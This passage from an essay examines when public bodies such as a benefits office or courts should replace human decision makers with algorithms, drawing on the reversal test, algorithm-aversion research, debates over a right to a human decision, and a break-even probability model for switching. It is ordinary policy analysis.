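Bostrom and Ord also offer a *double reversal test*, which is meant to account for the costs and risks of change. In their example, a poison in the water supply threatens to make everyone slightly less intelligent, and people offset it with a permanent gene therapy. Many years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave people more intelligent than they were originally. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord argue that if this rise in intelligence is welcome, it would have been good to use the therapy even without the poison.

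Similarly, suppose a new law requires the benefits office to have a person decide every child's claim, and the share of claims decided by the system falls from 30% to 20%. To bring the share back to 30%, the office lets the system decide renewals as well. Some years later the legislature repeals the law. The system can decide children's claims again, and its share will rise to 40% unless the office takes renewals away from it. If taking them away seems pointless, that is some reason to think the office should have automated renewals even without the new law.

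However, by the time of the repeal, the office has watched the system decide renewals for several years. If it leaves them automated, the reason may be good results that it didn't have at the start. Bostrom and Ord avoid this problem by assuming that the therapy is medically safe. In the benefits office, the dispute is usually about whether the system works. A manager can agree that a reliable system should decide 40% of claims and still doubt that this supplier's system is reliable.

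People who oppose change in either direction can also point to the disruption it causes. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the United States, where switching to the metric system might be more trouble than it is worth even though metric units are better. They answer that, in the case of raising intelligence, people would go through the disruption once and enjoy the benefits permanently. If moving to a new system caused 5,000 extra errors at the benefits office, and the system then prevented 2,000 errors a year, it would make up for the damage in two and a half years. But software is not permanent, and if the office went through the same upheaval every two years, it would never catch up.

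Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord think, and that they describe the burden of proof unclearly and overlook a way of meeting it. Conservatives might answer that when nobody can predict the effects of a change, a known, tolerable result is better than a gamble, whether or not the present arrangement is the best one. Bostrom and Ord reply to arguments from risk that uncertainty covers unexpectedly good results as well as bad ones, so it favours the status quo only if the expected harm is larger than the expected gain. That seems right, but an office can reasonably give extra weight to a disaster that would overwhelm its appeals tribunal.

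Both tests also deal only with consequences, so if claimants have a right to a decision by a person, neither test shows that the office may override it. If an office has already automated some decisions, the simple test is still a useful question to ask anyone who thinks the present share is exactly right.

### Swapping the starting point

Another way to look for status quo bias is to imagine that the algorithms came first. Behavioral Scientist's *Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence*, a satire by Jason Collins, describes a world in which algorithms have always made the important decisions and organisations are starting to use people instead. Collins proposes that nobody should deploy these "human decision makers" until they meet standards for bias, transparency, consistency and scientific quality. Readers can test which objections to automation depend on what is already in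 place by imagining that the benefits office has always used software and someone proposes hiring 100 caseworkers.

The objection that nobody can see how a decision was reached is weak, because it also applies to human decisions. Collins cites the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga's experiments on patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. Gazzaniga showed a chicken claw to one patient's left hemisphere, which handles speech, and a snowy scene to the right. The patient's left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, pointed to a picture of a shovel. The patient then explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Because these patients had an unusual condition, the experiment doesn't show how often caseworkers invent their reasons, but it does show that people can sincerely give a convincing explanation that is false. The office does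 better to ask for reasons that someone can check against the file, whether a person or an algorithm decides the claim.

Bias is also an objection to both people and programs, and human inconsistency looks much worse when the roles are swapped. Anyone proposing to replace one program with 100 people would have to justify letting the same claim succeed or fail depending on who opened it. Collins reports that when pathologists judged the severity of the same biopsies twice, their two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.63, where perfect agreement would give 1. He says that algorithms give the same decision every time if people enter the facts correctly. That is true of a fixed rule, but a large language model can answer the same question differently, so the office would have to test its consistency.

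Some good objections to software don't depend on which arrangement came first. Correlated error is one, because the software in the imaginary office would already carry that risk and hiring caseworkers would reduce it. Collins's satire also allows that people notice anomalies that rigid algorithms miss, and that a person can be held directly accountable. *Law and Empathy in the Automated State*, which otherwise defends responsible automation, adds the worry that human empathy could be lost.

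The objection about lost skills still partly holds. An office that gave up its software could keep a copy and run it again after updating the rules, but an office that gave up its caseworkers couldn't preserve their skills that way. The objection that the new option is unproven would count against hiring people in the imaginary office. It is therefore a reason to test whatever is new, and it gives no special support to human judgment.

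### A duty to automate

The legal scholar Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, wants the law to require automation in some cases. She observes that lawmakers have proposed hundreds of measures to restrict AI and virtually none that would require it where it has been shown to work better. They also tend to insist most firmly on a human decision maker when the stakes are high, which is when using the worse decision maker does most harm. Lobel proposes a right to demand automation, and a duty to provide it, when a system outperforms people. She would compare the two on six things:

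- how well they perform now, in accuracy, consistency, safety and speed
- how many people they can serve
- how far anyone can explain their decisions
- how easily anyone can trace and detect their failures
- how much they are likely to improve
- how the law assigns liability for their mistakes

Lobel's main precedent comes from aviation. International rules let aircraft fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. Regulators therefore already require pilots to hand over the controls where a small error could be disastrous. She concludes that people could learn to accept similar requirements elsewhere.

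The example supports a narrower duty than the one she wants. Holding an altitude is a single task with a measurable answer, and trained pilots stay in the cockpit to watch the autopilot and take over if it fails. Regulators also make the permission depend on the accuracy of the instruments. A similar rule for the benefits office might require software to do the arithmetic on every award, but it would not follow that software should decide who is disabled.

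Some of Lobel's other examples show how specific the proof would have to be. JPMorgan Chase's COIN program takes seconds to interpret commercial loan agreements that used to take legal staff 360,000 hours a year. That is evidence of speed, but a duty to automate would also need evidence of accuracy. Lobel also cites a study by Amit Haim that found algorithmic tools helped caseworkers who investigate child abuse. This supports giving caseworkers algorithmic advice, but it doesn't show how the tools would do alone. Lobel says that 94% of serious crashes are due to human error, but that figure doesn't show how often a machine would crash if it replaced those drivers.

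Lobel doesn't say how to weigh the six comparisons against one another. A system might be more accurate than caseworkers but much worse at revealing its mistakes. Someone would have to decide whether such a system counts as better before the duty could apply.

A duty to automate also needs stronger evidence than a permission. If a regulator wrongly permits one office to automate, the others can see what happens and keep their caseworkers. But if it wrongly requires every office to adopt the same system, the error affects all of them, and soon there are no caseworkers left to compare the system with. Good results in one place may not carry over to another, as hospitals found with Epic's sepsis tool, so the evidence would have to come from several offices. The duty would also have to lapse if a later version of the system did worse.

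If a good test result obliges an office to automate, a manager who wants to keep the caseworkers has a strong reason never to run the test. A duty to automate would therefore have to start with a duty to test the algorithm.

Lobel's proposal resembles default trust in its burden of proof, because people can go on deciding until someone has shown that the system is better. Her proposal then requires the office to automate, whereas default trust only permits it.

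### Errors without visible victims

Suppose caseworkers would wrongly refuse 8,000 claims a year, the system would wrongly refuse 6,000, and 3,000 of these are the same claims. Replacing the caseworkers would spare 5,000 people a wrongful refusal but wrongly refuse 3,000 others. Those 3,000 could be easy to find. Some would have won the same benefit from a caseworker a year earlier, and a journalist could interview them on television. If the office keeps its caseworkers, the 5,000 receive refusal letters that look like any others. Nobody can identify them unless the office runs the system alongside the caseworkers and investigates the cases where they disagree.

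This gets worse because, as Bostrom and Ord explain, people tend to give more weight to losing something than to missing an equal gain. They describe an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the description said that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same average result. Only 22% chose the same programme when the description said that 400 people would die. A report on the benefits office's trial could likewise describe one set of results as 5,000 people spared or as 3,000 new victims, so it ought to give both numbers.

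Delay is also hard to see. A decision that arrives a year late can still be correct, so a count of wrong decisions would miss the harm. In The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms*, Coglianese and Lai mention an IRS estimate from early 2022 that as many as 35 million returns from the previous year were still backlogged.

Discrimination may also be easier to find in software. An auditor can give a system the same claim twice, changing only the claimant's sex, and repeat this thousands of times. Testing caseworkers this way would take many realistic fake claims, and the caseworkers might notice that they were fake. Coglianese's ACUS report adds that it is surely easier to retrain one algorithm than two million federal employees. The testing advantage disappears if the auditor can't get access to the system, and the report acknowledges that private contractors may claim a right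 to keep details of their algorithms secret.

This shows that the absence of a scandal is poor evidence that the caseworkers are doing well, but not that they make more mistakes than the system would.

### Algorithm aversion

If people dislike algorithms for bad reasons, their support for default trust deserves less weight. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) reviews the research on *algorithm aversion*, a preference for human forecasters or decision makers over algorithms. This preference looks like a serious mistake when the algorithm does better, but it is sensible when people do. When nobody has compared them, it could be either, and the burden of proof matters most in those cases.

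In the best-known experiments, published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose between an algorithm's forecasts and a person's. Participants who had watched the algorithm make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the person. People seem to forgive human mistakes more readily than an algorithm's.

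In a benefits office, there is some reason to forgive a caseworker more readily than a system, even though this can seem irrational when the system has the better record. Claimants can infer rather little about the other 99 caseworkers from one caseworker's mistake. A mistake by the system may mean that it will refuse every similar claim, so it makes sense to react more strongly until someone has found the cause.

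Later research doesn't support the idea that people simply dislike algorithms. Sunstein and Gaffe report a 2019 study in which Noah Castelo and colleagues found that people preferred algorithms for driving directions, data analysis and weather forecasts, but preferred humans for recommending romantic partners, writing news articles and composing songs. Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported in the same year that people often preferred algorithmic to human judgment, which researchers call *algorithm appreciation*. People are also more inclined to choose an algorithm over a random stranger than over an expert. In 2023 Castelo reported that perceived corruption reduces algorithm aversion, so an office that trusts its own staff may be wrong to assume that the public does too.

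People may also object to algorithms more in surveys than in practice. In a 2024 working paper, Logg and Rachel Schlund found that people relied on algorithmic advice more consistently when they made real judgments than when they answered hypothetical questions. A survey asking the public whether a computer should decide disability claims might therefore overstate the resistance the benefits office would meet.

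The research is a limited guide to public decisions because most of it comes from Western countries, especially the United States, and much of it is about which forecast or advice people want for themselves. Someone who likes to plan their own holidays may not object to software deciding a benefit claim. Sunstein and Gaffe also accept that people can reasonably care about things besides accuracy, such as taking responsibility for their own choices.

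Sunstein and Gaffe suggest that clear evidence of an algorithm's advantages could overcome the mistaken kind of aversion. In the benefits office, someone would first have to collect that evidence. Until then, pointing out that a defender of the caseworkers is biased doesn't show that the system is better, and the managers who chose the supplier may well be biased too.

### When a default becomes a veto

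Defenders of default trust can accept much of this. They can reply that the default only settles what happens while the evidence is missing, and that the office can still test the system. On this view, the caseworkers lose their protection once the supplier has met the burden of proof, so the default shields existing errors only until someone looks for them.

That is a good reply if somebody can compare the system's decisions with the caseworkers'. But if the benefits office refuses to release its records of the caseworkers' decisions, and then rejects the system because nobody has made the comparison, the default is a veto in practice. The same is true if the law forbids trials on real claims and the regulator accepts no other evidence.

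The reply also fails if the standard of proof keeps changing. Suppose the system does well on 200 claims and the office asks for 5,000. It does well on those, and the office asks to see how it performs in a recession. Each request may be reasonable, but a supplier who can't learn in advance what result would be enough has little reason to pay for the next trial. The office can avoid this by writing down before the first trial what result would persuade it, who will pay and when it will decide.

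Some evidence can't exist until the software starts deciding claims. Claimants may fill in their forms differently once they know that software reads them, and running the system silently beside the caseworkers won't reveal this. If the office insists on that evidence first, no supplier can meet the burden of proof. The office could instead let the system decide a small random share of claims for six months, with caseworkers ready to take those claims back.

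## Deciding whether accuracy is enough: the claim to a human decision

Suppose the benefits office lets the system decide a random share of claims for six months, and the system gets 6% of its claims wrong while the caseworkers get 8% of theirs wrong. Further trials confirm the result. Some people would still want caseworkers to decide, because they think a claimant has a right to a decision by a person. If they are correct, no evidence about error rates can meet the burden of proof, and the office should stop asking the supplier for it.

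If claimants had such a right and 65% of them chose a caseworker, the office would make about 7,300 mistakes in every 100,000 claims, compared with 6,000 if the system decided them all. The reasons for the right have to justify those 1,300 or so extra mistakes.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at Chicago, examines the main reasons for such a right and finds that none supports a general one. He argues that every system already contains human decisions, since people choose its data and goal, so the right means something only if a person must exercise judgment after the system has classified a particular claimant. European data protection law already has a qualified right of this kind. Huq limits his argument to governments making many similar decisions with plenty of past data, such as those on benefits and bail, and leaves out much of what happens at trials.

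### Someone who could stand in your place

In "Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment" (2019), the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. A juror who convicts someone of theft lives under the same law and could one day be the defendant. Software can't go to prison, so it can't judge on those terms, however much the technology improves. The scholars suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when robots can also be defendants.

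Some judges have a similar worry. Neilson (2026) reports in *The AI fear keeping a Chief Justice up at night* that Peter Quinlan, Chief Justice of Western Australia, thinks AI's lack of conscious experience could make law "inhuman". The Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel, quoted in the ABA Journal's *Letters From Our Readers*, says people want "a human being struggling through the difficulties of a case".

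In practice, a reversal of roles can be unlikely. A judge who fines a man for sleeping in a doorway is subject to the same law but will probably never have to sleep in one. Reversal is more likely for benefits caseworkers, since anyone can become disabled. But the officials who choose an automated system can become disabled too, and the system would then decide their claims. If it is enough that the people responsible for a procedure could become subject to it, an automated office can meet that requirement.

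The argument is more convincing for criminal juries, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example, than for caseworkers who check whether someone has paid enough contributions. A jury condemns the defendant on behalf of the community, which a caseworker doesn't do.

Huq is not persuaded that a legitimate state must involve each person in its decisions, but he concedes that his legal examples probably can't refute the idea. I think he is right, and the same concession applies to Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument. Someone who accepts their view of equality can still insist on human juries, whatever trials of the algorithms show.

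### Being heard

People may want to take part in a decision even when doing so doesn't change the result. Huq doubts that this supports a right to a human decision. Going before an official can be humiliating, especially for people on benefits, who may have a hurried stranger go through their failings. He suggests that an impersonal system could be kinder, and mentions Woebot, an automated therapy program that users found easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. A benefits office could test this suggestion by asking its claimants.

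Huq also considers people who accept that the decision was correct but hope for mercy. He answers that nobody is entitled to mercy, so it can't be the basis of a right. That doesn't seem to follow, because a prisoner with no right to a pardon can still have a right to have someone consider the request. A system that applies a fixed rule gives nobody the chance to make an exception.

A claimant may also have information that the system lacks. In an example Huq takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, Catherine Taylor of Arkansas was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it.

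Letting everyone in Taylor's position appeal to a person can create more errors than it corrects. Huq argues that the reviewer will also see people whom the system refused correctly, and will believe some of them. Suppose the system refuses 40,000 claims, 4,000 of them wrongly, and everyone appeals. A reviewer who overturns 70% of the wrong refusals and 10% of the right ones corrects 2,800 errors and makes 3,600 new ones. Huq adds that the people who appeal may be the wealthier and better informed, not the ones with the best cases.

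Huq's evidence includes American sentencing. After the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, the differences between judges' sentences grew sharply and in some places almost doubled. He also cites studies in which probation officers made a risk tool's predictions less accurate when they overrode it.

In the benefits example, though, the two kinds of mistake aren't equally bad. If wrongly refusing a disabled person does at least 1.3 times as much harm as wrongly paying someone else, the review is worth having, ignoring its running costs. Probation officers were also second-guessing a prediction, whereas Taylor could show that a record was wrong. A review limited to such factual errors would probably do much better than one that lets officials reconsider everything.

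Huq would prefer to correct the data for everyone, since fixing one person's case can leave the fault in place. The office can correct both the data and the individual case, and successful appeals are one way to find the fault. Huq accepts that individual reviews might help diagnose faults, but thinks audits are usually a better use of the money.

### Someone to answer for the decision

If a caseworker refuses a claim, the claimant can ask that caseworker why, complain to a manager and perhaps see the caseworker disciplined. If the refusal is automated, there may be nobody to ask. *What's in the Box?* (Olsen, Slosser and colleagues, 2019) describes a related fear, that officials will defer to the machine so completely that nobody is really accountable even when a person signs the decision.

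Someone can be accountable for a decision without having made it. A named official could be responsible for the system, with the power to correct its decisions, pay compensation and switch it off. That official might be easier to hold to account than 100 caseworkers who can each blame the manual. A legislature can require such an official before an algorithm takes over.

A caseworker's ability to refuse would be harder to replace. A caseworker told to apply a cruel or unlawful rule can object, resign or go to a journalist. Many don't, and people carried out much of the harm in the Dutch childcare benefits affair. Still, 100 people who might object are some protection against a government that wants to do something terrible, and better accuracy would not make up for losing that protection.

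### Being treated as an individual

Another common complaint is that an algorithm judges people by what others like them have done. Huq points out that human decision makers do this too, and that an algorithm can also use facts about the individual. He sees nothing wrong with using group evidence to make predictions. A government that requires seat belts, for example, relies on statistics about drivers in general.

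He takes the complaint more seriously when the decision is about what someone did in the past. He adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver shows a blue screen 90% of the time, so its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue. If the screen had been another colour, the friend would have noticed, but the owner would still have believed it was blue.

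Suppose 90% of claimants with a certain pattern of earnings have hidden income. A fraud finding based only on the pattern is like the owner's belief, because it would be the same if this claimant were honest, while a finding based on her bank statements is like the friend's. Huq notes that penalties based on the pattern also don't deter fraud, because honest claimants with the same pattern would be penalised anyway.

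Huq then sets the point aside, partly because deterrence is the state's interest and not the claimant's. An honest claimant penalised for what other people did still has a complaint of her own, but it is about the evidence and would be equally valid if a caseworker had relied on the pattern. The remedy is to require individual evidence before any person or system finds fraud.

The same goes for facts that people can't control. The fullest version of COMPAS, the American risk tool, takes account of whether a defendant's parents divorced. This may improve the predictions, but a court could still think it unfair to hold the divorce against him. It could tell the developer to leave that question out, and tell judges to ignore the answer.

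### A right to a better machine

Huq also considers the wider effects of human decisions. They slow the state down, which might be valuable if the alternative is, for example, fully automated drone strikes. They leave room for the law to develop, whereas the designers of a machine-learning tool have to specify its goal completely in advance. He accepts these as reasons to keep people in some decisions, but doubts that an individual right is a good way to do it. A single claimant has little power against a government, and whether she asks for a human decision is a matter of chance.

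He tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual standards of performance. He wants courts to be able to enforce the right, and says more work is needed on what due process, privacy and equality require of a system.

Under this proposal, a claimant could sue over a bad system without having to show that a caseworker would have done better. But "common standards of industry performance" are a weak test if the whole industry performs badly. Like Malgieri and Pasquale's five requirements, they also don't compare the system with the human baseline.

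Huq also leaves more decisions to people than the title of his proposal suggests. He says governments should not use machines where there is nothing measurable to predict, or where the decision involves an ethical judgment. That leaves many court decisions with people. He presents this as a technical limit, and in 2020 it was one, since the tools he had in mind could only classify and predict. Large language models can now discuss an ethical question at length. But still nobody can measure a system's error rate on a question without an agreed answer, so the supplier cannot prove that the system decides better than a person.

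Yuval Shany, a former chair of the UN Human Rights Committee, argues instead for a guaranteed human decision in "The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision Under International Human Rights Law" (2023). Existing treaties, such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, offer him some support. The Covenant guarantees a fair hearing by a "competent, independent and impartial tribunal", and its drafters in the 1950s and 1960s presumably had people in mind. But an automated system might one day meet that standard, so guaranteeing a human decision may require a new right.

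Putting the right to a human decision in a treaty would stop a government from abandoning it for a small saving, but accuracy could still matter. Governments may limit many human rights if they have a good enough reason and the limit is proportionate. Unless the treaty made the right absolute, a government that could show the system prevented 2,000 wrong decisions a year would argue that this was a good enough reason to limit it.

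### How much explanation to require

People who want a human to decide often object that an algorithm can't explain itself. In "Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?" (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues reply that critics ask for more transparency from algorithms than people provide. A judge gives ordinary reasons, such as that the witness was unreliable, and nobody asks her to describe what happened in her brain. Zerilli and colleagues argue that a similar level of explanation should be enough for an algorithm.

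Olsen and colleagues reach much the same view from administrative law. In their example, a Danish parent asks for compensation for earnings lost while caring for a sick child, and the authority refuses because the illness isn't "serious" in the legal sense. To challenge the refusal, the parent needs to know how the authority applied that word to the child's illness. The mathematics inside the system wouldn't help her. Olsen and colleagues would hold people and machines to the same existing duty to give reasons, and they oppose any stricter rule for machines.

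They propose an "administrative Turing test", after Alan Turing's idea of testing a machine by whether people can tell its answers from a person's. The authority could use the system's decisions only if a caseworker could not immediately tell them from human ones. The test would catch obviously strange explanations, but a system that imitates the caseworkers' bad habits would pass. A system could also write an excellent explanation unrelated to how it reached the result.

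Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue in "Algorithmic and human decision making: for a double standard of transparency" (2022) that algorithms should be more transparent than people in some situations, and they apply this to self-driving vehicles, among other cases. This is understandable, since people think in similar ways. When a caseworker says that a medical report was out of date, we therefore know roughly what she means and what else she would do. A system might output the same reason when its decision depended on the report's page layout.

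Olsen and colleagues have the better argument about individual claimants. An office should not have to meet a higher standard in what it tells a claimant because it uses software. But Günther and Kasirzadeh seem right that whoever approves the system should hold it to a higher standard, because one hidden fault could affect every claim. The office can therefore ask the supplier for much more detailed evidence of how the system works than it puts in a refusal letter.

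### What people say they want

In *Worse Than Human?*, Bambauer and Risch asked more than 4,000 people in the United States whether they would want a person or an algorithm to make a decision about them. Each respondent read one of four stories, about a coffee shop gift card, a fine for a traffic offence, a bank loan or a place in a clinical trial. The survey software randomly assigned the decision to a person or an algorithm, showed the respondent how the two compared, and let the respondent keep the assigned decision maker or switch to the other.

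With everything else equal, 65% of the respondents chose the person when they didn't know either error rate, 60% when both rates were low and 64% when both were high. But they readily switched to the algorithm when it was faster, cheaper or more accurate, and cost mattered to them even more than accuracy. Higher stakes made them slightly more likely to prefer a person. The initial assignment had a larger effect, so part of the apparent preference for people may be a preference for whatever is already in place.

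Most of these respondents seem to have treated a human decision as a preference rather than a right they would refuse to trade away. However, Bambauer and Risch deliberately left out criminal sentencing, and losing a gift card is far less serious than losing the income you live on. Their results cast doubt on the claim that the public insists on human decisions everywhere, but they provide little evidence about disability benefits.

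In "Having Your Day in Robot Court", Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia report two experiments in which ordinary people rated legal proceedings before human and AI judges. Participants rated the proceedings before AI judges as less fair, but giving the parties a hearing and making the AI's decisions easier to interpret narrowed the gap. An automated court may therefore be able to offer some of what people want from a human judge. The cases were hypothetical, though, and someone who has just lost a real case may feel differently.

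Even a reliable survey could not settle whether claimants have a right to a human decision. If 80% of them were happy with the system, the other 20% might still have that right. Surveys are more useful for deciding whether to offer a choice. A claimant should be able to give up the right in return for a quicker answer if it exists to protect her, but that isn't her decision alone if the right protects equality between citizens, as Brennan-Marquez and Henderson hold.

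### Courts as a test case

In June 2026 the Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026) appeared as a draft for public comment. They would apply to all Indian courts, and to tribunals and commissions that decide disputes.

The draft puts the burden of proof on those who oppose tools that assist the courts, such as transcription or translation: "unless proved otherwise, the presumption shall be in favour of responsible adoption". Anyone who refuses to permit such a tool must give written reasons. But no court may reach a judgment or a finding of fact through an algorithm alone. The draft describes this ban as absolute, so it would apply even if a supplier proved that its system makes half as many mistakes as the judges.

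The draft also bans risk scores for any purpose in court proceedings, including bail, even if a judge makes the final decision. This ban is harder to defend, because a judge deciding on bail must still predict whether the defendant will flee, only without a score. Huq cites a study of domestic violence cases which estimated that machine-led release decisions could cut the share of released defendants who reoffend from 20% to 10%, though he notes that other researchers doubt anyone can predict individual violence. India may have good reasons to distrust such scores, especially where police records reflect prejudice. Those reasons justify demanding strong evidence for a tool, but the draft would ban even a tool that had it.

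The Gujarat High Court had released a stricter policy in April. *Gujarat High Court releases strict policy on use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gujarat Samachar, 2026) reports that the policy bars AI from judicial reasoning and from drafting substantive orders. The national draft would let a judge consider AI output on the merits of a case as advice, provided the judge evaluates it independently.

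Judges mostly agree that judging should stay human. *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, in Scottish Legal News, reports the view of one retired member of the UK Supreme Court. Judges know the work better than anyone, but Whately's warning about experts who favour whatever raises them above outsiders also applies to them.

Zoe McCallum makes the opposite case in *I would rather be judged by a robot* (2026), a playful essay on the media law blog Inforrm. Its title attributes the preference to "Claude". McCallum argues that an AI judge doesn't get hungry, whereas a well-known study found that parole boards were far more generous just after lunch. Other researchers have questioned that study because the order of the cases wasn't random. McCallum responds to the objection that AI is biased by citing figures on British judges. The share who are black has risen from 1.4%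 to 1.6% in ten years, and 70% are former barristers.

These figures describe judges' backgrounds rather than their decisions, so they don't establish that an AI would be less biased. They are stronger evidence against the idea that a judge could stand in the defendant's place. If most judges come from one profession and few have ever been poor, that exchange of roles is mostly theoretical. This is at least as much a reason to appoint different judges or use juries as it is to use software.

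Downes (2026), a short reply to the essay *I would rather be judged by a robot* under the same title, accepts that people are more biased than AI but says the essay misses why it feels wrong to be judged by a machine. He says it feels wrong because people sense countless small differences between cases that they can't put into words, and because AI systems are "still toys" compared with a brain with 86 billion neurons.

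That is an argument about accuracy. If judges sense relevant things that a system misses, they should reach better decisions than the system, and experiments can test whether they do. A feeling that a judge can't put into words may also be prejudice. Paar (2026) similarly argues that AI lacks the social skills to find facts, the legal skills to assess them and the ability to justify a decision, and that these are differences in kind. But researchers can test each of these abilities, and the argument would no longer hold if a system passed.

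### Sorting decisions

An official can start by asking whether a decision has a right answer that someone could check later. Examples include whether a claimant has paid enough contributions and how much an award comes to. These decisions involve no condemnation of the claimant, and the law leaves no room for discretion. Accuracy should therefore settle whether a person or an algorithm decides, and speed and cost should matter only between equally accurate options. The claimant still needs a way to correct a wrong record, but has no good claim to have a person do the calculation.

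Disability claims are different, because the claimant often knows things that aren't on the form and can lose her home if she is wrongly refused. Accuracy still matters, but the office should also require a chance for her to be heard, reasons she can check, and an official with the power to correct mistakes. A fraud finding also needs individual evidence. The office can set these as conditions and test its caseworkers against them too. If a system meets the conditions and makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers, there is a good case for replacing them, but there may not be if it gives no usable reasons.

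Accuracy does not settle who should decide how long a prison sentence should be, or whether a child would be better off away from parents who love her but can't cope. An algorithm may be the best way to establish some of the facts in these decisions, but someone must also choose between values where the law leaves the choice open, and no test can show which choice was correct. The role of accuracy in criminal verdicts is more disputed. Whether the defendant fired the gun is a question of fact, so people who reject Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument could give accuracy much more weight there, while people who accept it would keep the jury.

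If a legislature wants to keep a decision human on principle, it should state this in the law and explain why. Otherwise suppliers will go on paying for trials that could never have won approval for their algorithms.

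## Setting how strong the proof must be

Where accuracy should settle who decides, an office must still choose how sure it needs to be that the system is more accurate before handing over the decisions. It can set this standard of proof by estimating how much harm it would do by switching to a less accurate system, and comparing that with the harm of keeping a less accurate human decision maker.

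### The break-even probability

Suppose that switching from caseworkers to a system gains *G* if the system is better and loses *L* if it is worse. Both can be numbers of wrong decisions or sums of money, as long as they use the same unit. If *p* is the probability that the system is better, the office can expect to gain from switching when

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

which is the same as

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*)

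If the harm from a bad switch would equal the benefit from a good one, the threshold is 50%, which is the civil courts' "more likely than not" standard. If the harm would be three times the benefit, the threshold is 75%. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold for conviction is 10/11, or about 91%.

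Demanding 99% certainty implies that *L* is 99 times *G*, which is hard to defend by counting errors. If an office makes 10,000 decisions a year, people get 12% of them wrong, and a system that works as promised will get 9% wrong, then a good switch prevents 300 errors a year. To justify the demand, a bad switch would have to add 29,700 errors a year, which is more than the number of decisions the office makes. Even a system that got every case wrong would add only 8,800, and the threshold would then be about 97%.

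So people who insist on 99% must believe that an error by the system would do more harm than an error by a caseworker, or that the harm would continue long after the office noticed. They may be right, and correlated error is one reason to think so, but they should say which they believe and roughly how large the difference is. An official who can't put a figure on *L* can use the formula backwards to find the value that a proposed standard implies.

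The office also needs an estimate of *p*. In the earlier example, where reviewers rechecked 200 decisions from each side, it was about 78%. That justifies switching if a bad switch would do up to three and a half times as much harm as a good one would do good. But the 78% holds only if the reviewers were right and next year's claims resemble the sample. If there is a one-in-twenty chance that a trial was misleading, as the developer's figures for Epic's sepsis tool were, the office can't be 99% sure, however large the trial.

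### Ways to switch

The formula applies to a single, final choice, but an office usually has other options. Suppose its advisers think there is an 80% chance that the system works as promised and gets 9% of cases wrong, and a 20% chance that it gets 20% wrong. Then *G* is 300 errors a year and *L* is 800, so the threshold is about 73%, a little below the advisers' 80%. On average, a permanent switch would prevent 80 errors a year, or 160 over two years.

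The office could instead run a pilot in which the system decides a random tenth of cases for a year. This prevents only 8 errors on average in the first year, but by the end the office knows whether the system is good. If it is, the system decides every case in the second year and prevents 300 errors. If it isn't, the caseworkers go back to deciding every case. The second year therefore prevents 0.8 × 300 = 240 errors on average, which brings the two-year total to 248.

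A third option is to give the system every case from the start but keep the ability to undo the switch after a year. That prevents 80 errors in the first year and 240 in the second, or 320 in total.

Now suppose the office counts the extra errors of a bad system double, perhaps because a tribunal couldn't cope with them all arriving together. *L* rises to 1,600 and the threshold to 84%, so 80% is no longer enough. The expected changes in errors over two years are:

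| | Every error counts once | A bad system's extra errors count double |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent switch | −160 | +160 |
| Pilot on a tenth of cases for a year, then the better option | −248 | −232 |
| Full switch that the office can undo after a year | −320 | −160 |

With double counting, the pilot has the best result. Its result hardly changes, because a bad system would decide only 1,000 cases before the office stopped it.

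Being able to reverse the switch can matter as much as accuracy. In the middle column, the permanent and reversible switches use the same system, yet the reversible one prevents twice as many errors. To prevent as many, a permanent switch would need a system that, when it works as promised, gets 8% of cases wrong instead of 9%. An office may therefore do better with a slightly less accurate system that it can abandon than with a more accurate one on a long contract.

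A pilot also needs much weaker evidence to start. Over two years, it prevents 330 errors if the system is good and adds 80 if it is bad. If all errors count equally, the pilot is worth running when the system has more than about a 20% chance of being good. An official who thinks the system is probably worse than the caseworkers can still have good reason to try it on a tenth of cases.

These figures assume that a year is long enough to learn the algorithm's error rate. If reviewers recheck the 1,000 pilot decisions, they can easily tell a rate of 9% from one of 20%. If the possible rates were 11% and 13%, they would draw the wrong conclusion about one time in six, though the mistake would matter much less. The figures also leave out the cost of keeping caseworkers available. That cost is lower in a pilot, because caseworkers still decide nine-tenths of the cases. After a full switch, the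 office would have to pay them to stand by, and their skills might fade.

Unlike running a pilot, waiting doesn't by itself produce evidence. If the office waits a year and learns nothing, it halves the benefit of a permanent switch, from 160 errors prevented to 80. If another office's trial settles the question during that year, waiting prevents 240 errors, nearly as many as the pilot. Anyone who proposes a delay should therefore be able to say what the office will learn during it.

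### How many miles prove a car safe?

Researchers have studied the difficulty of obtaining strong proof most closely in driverless cars, where software replaces drivers rather than officials. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how far such cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do.

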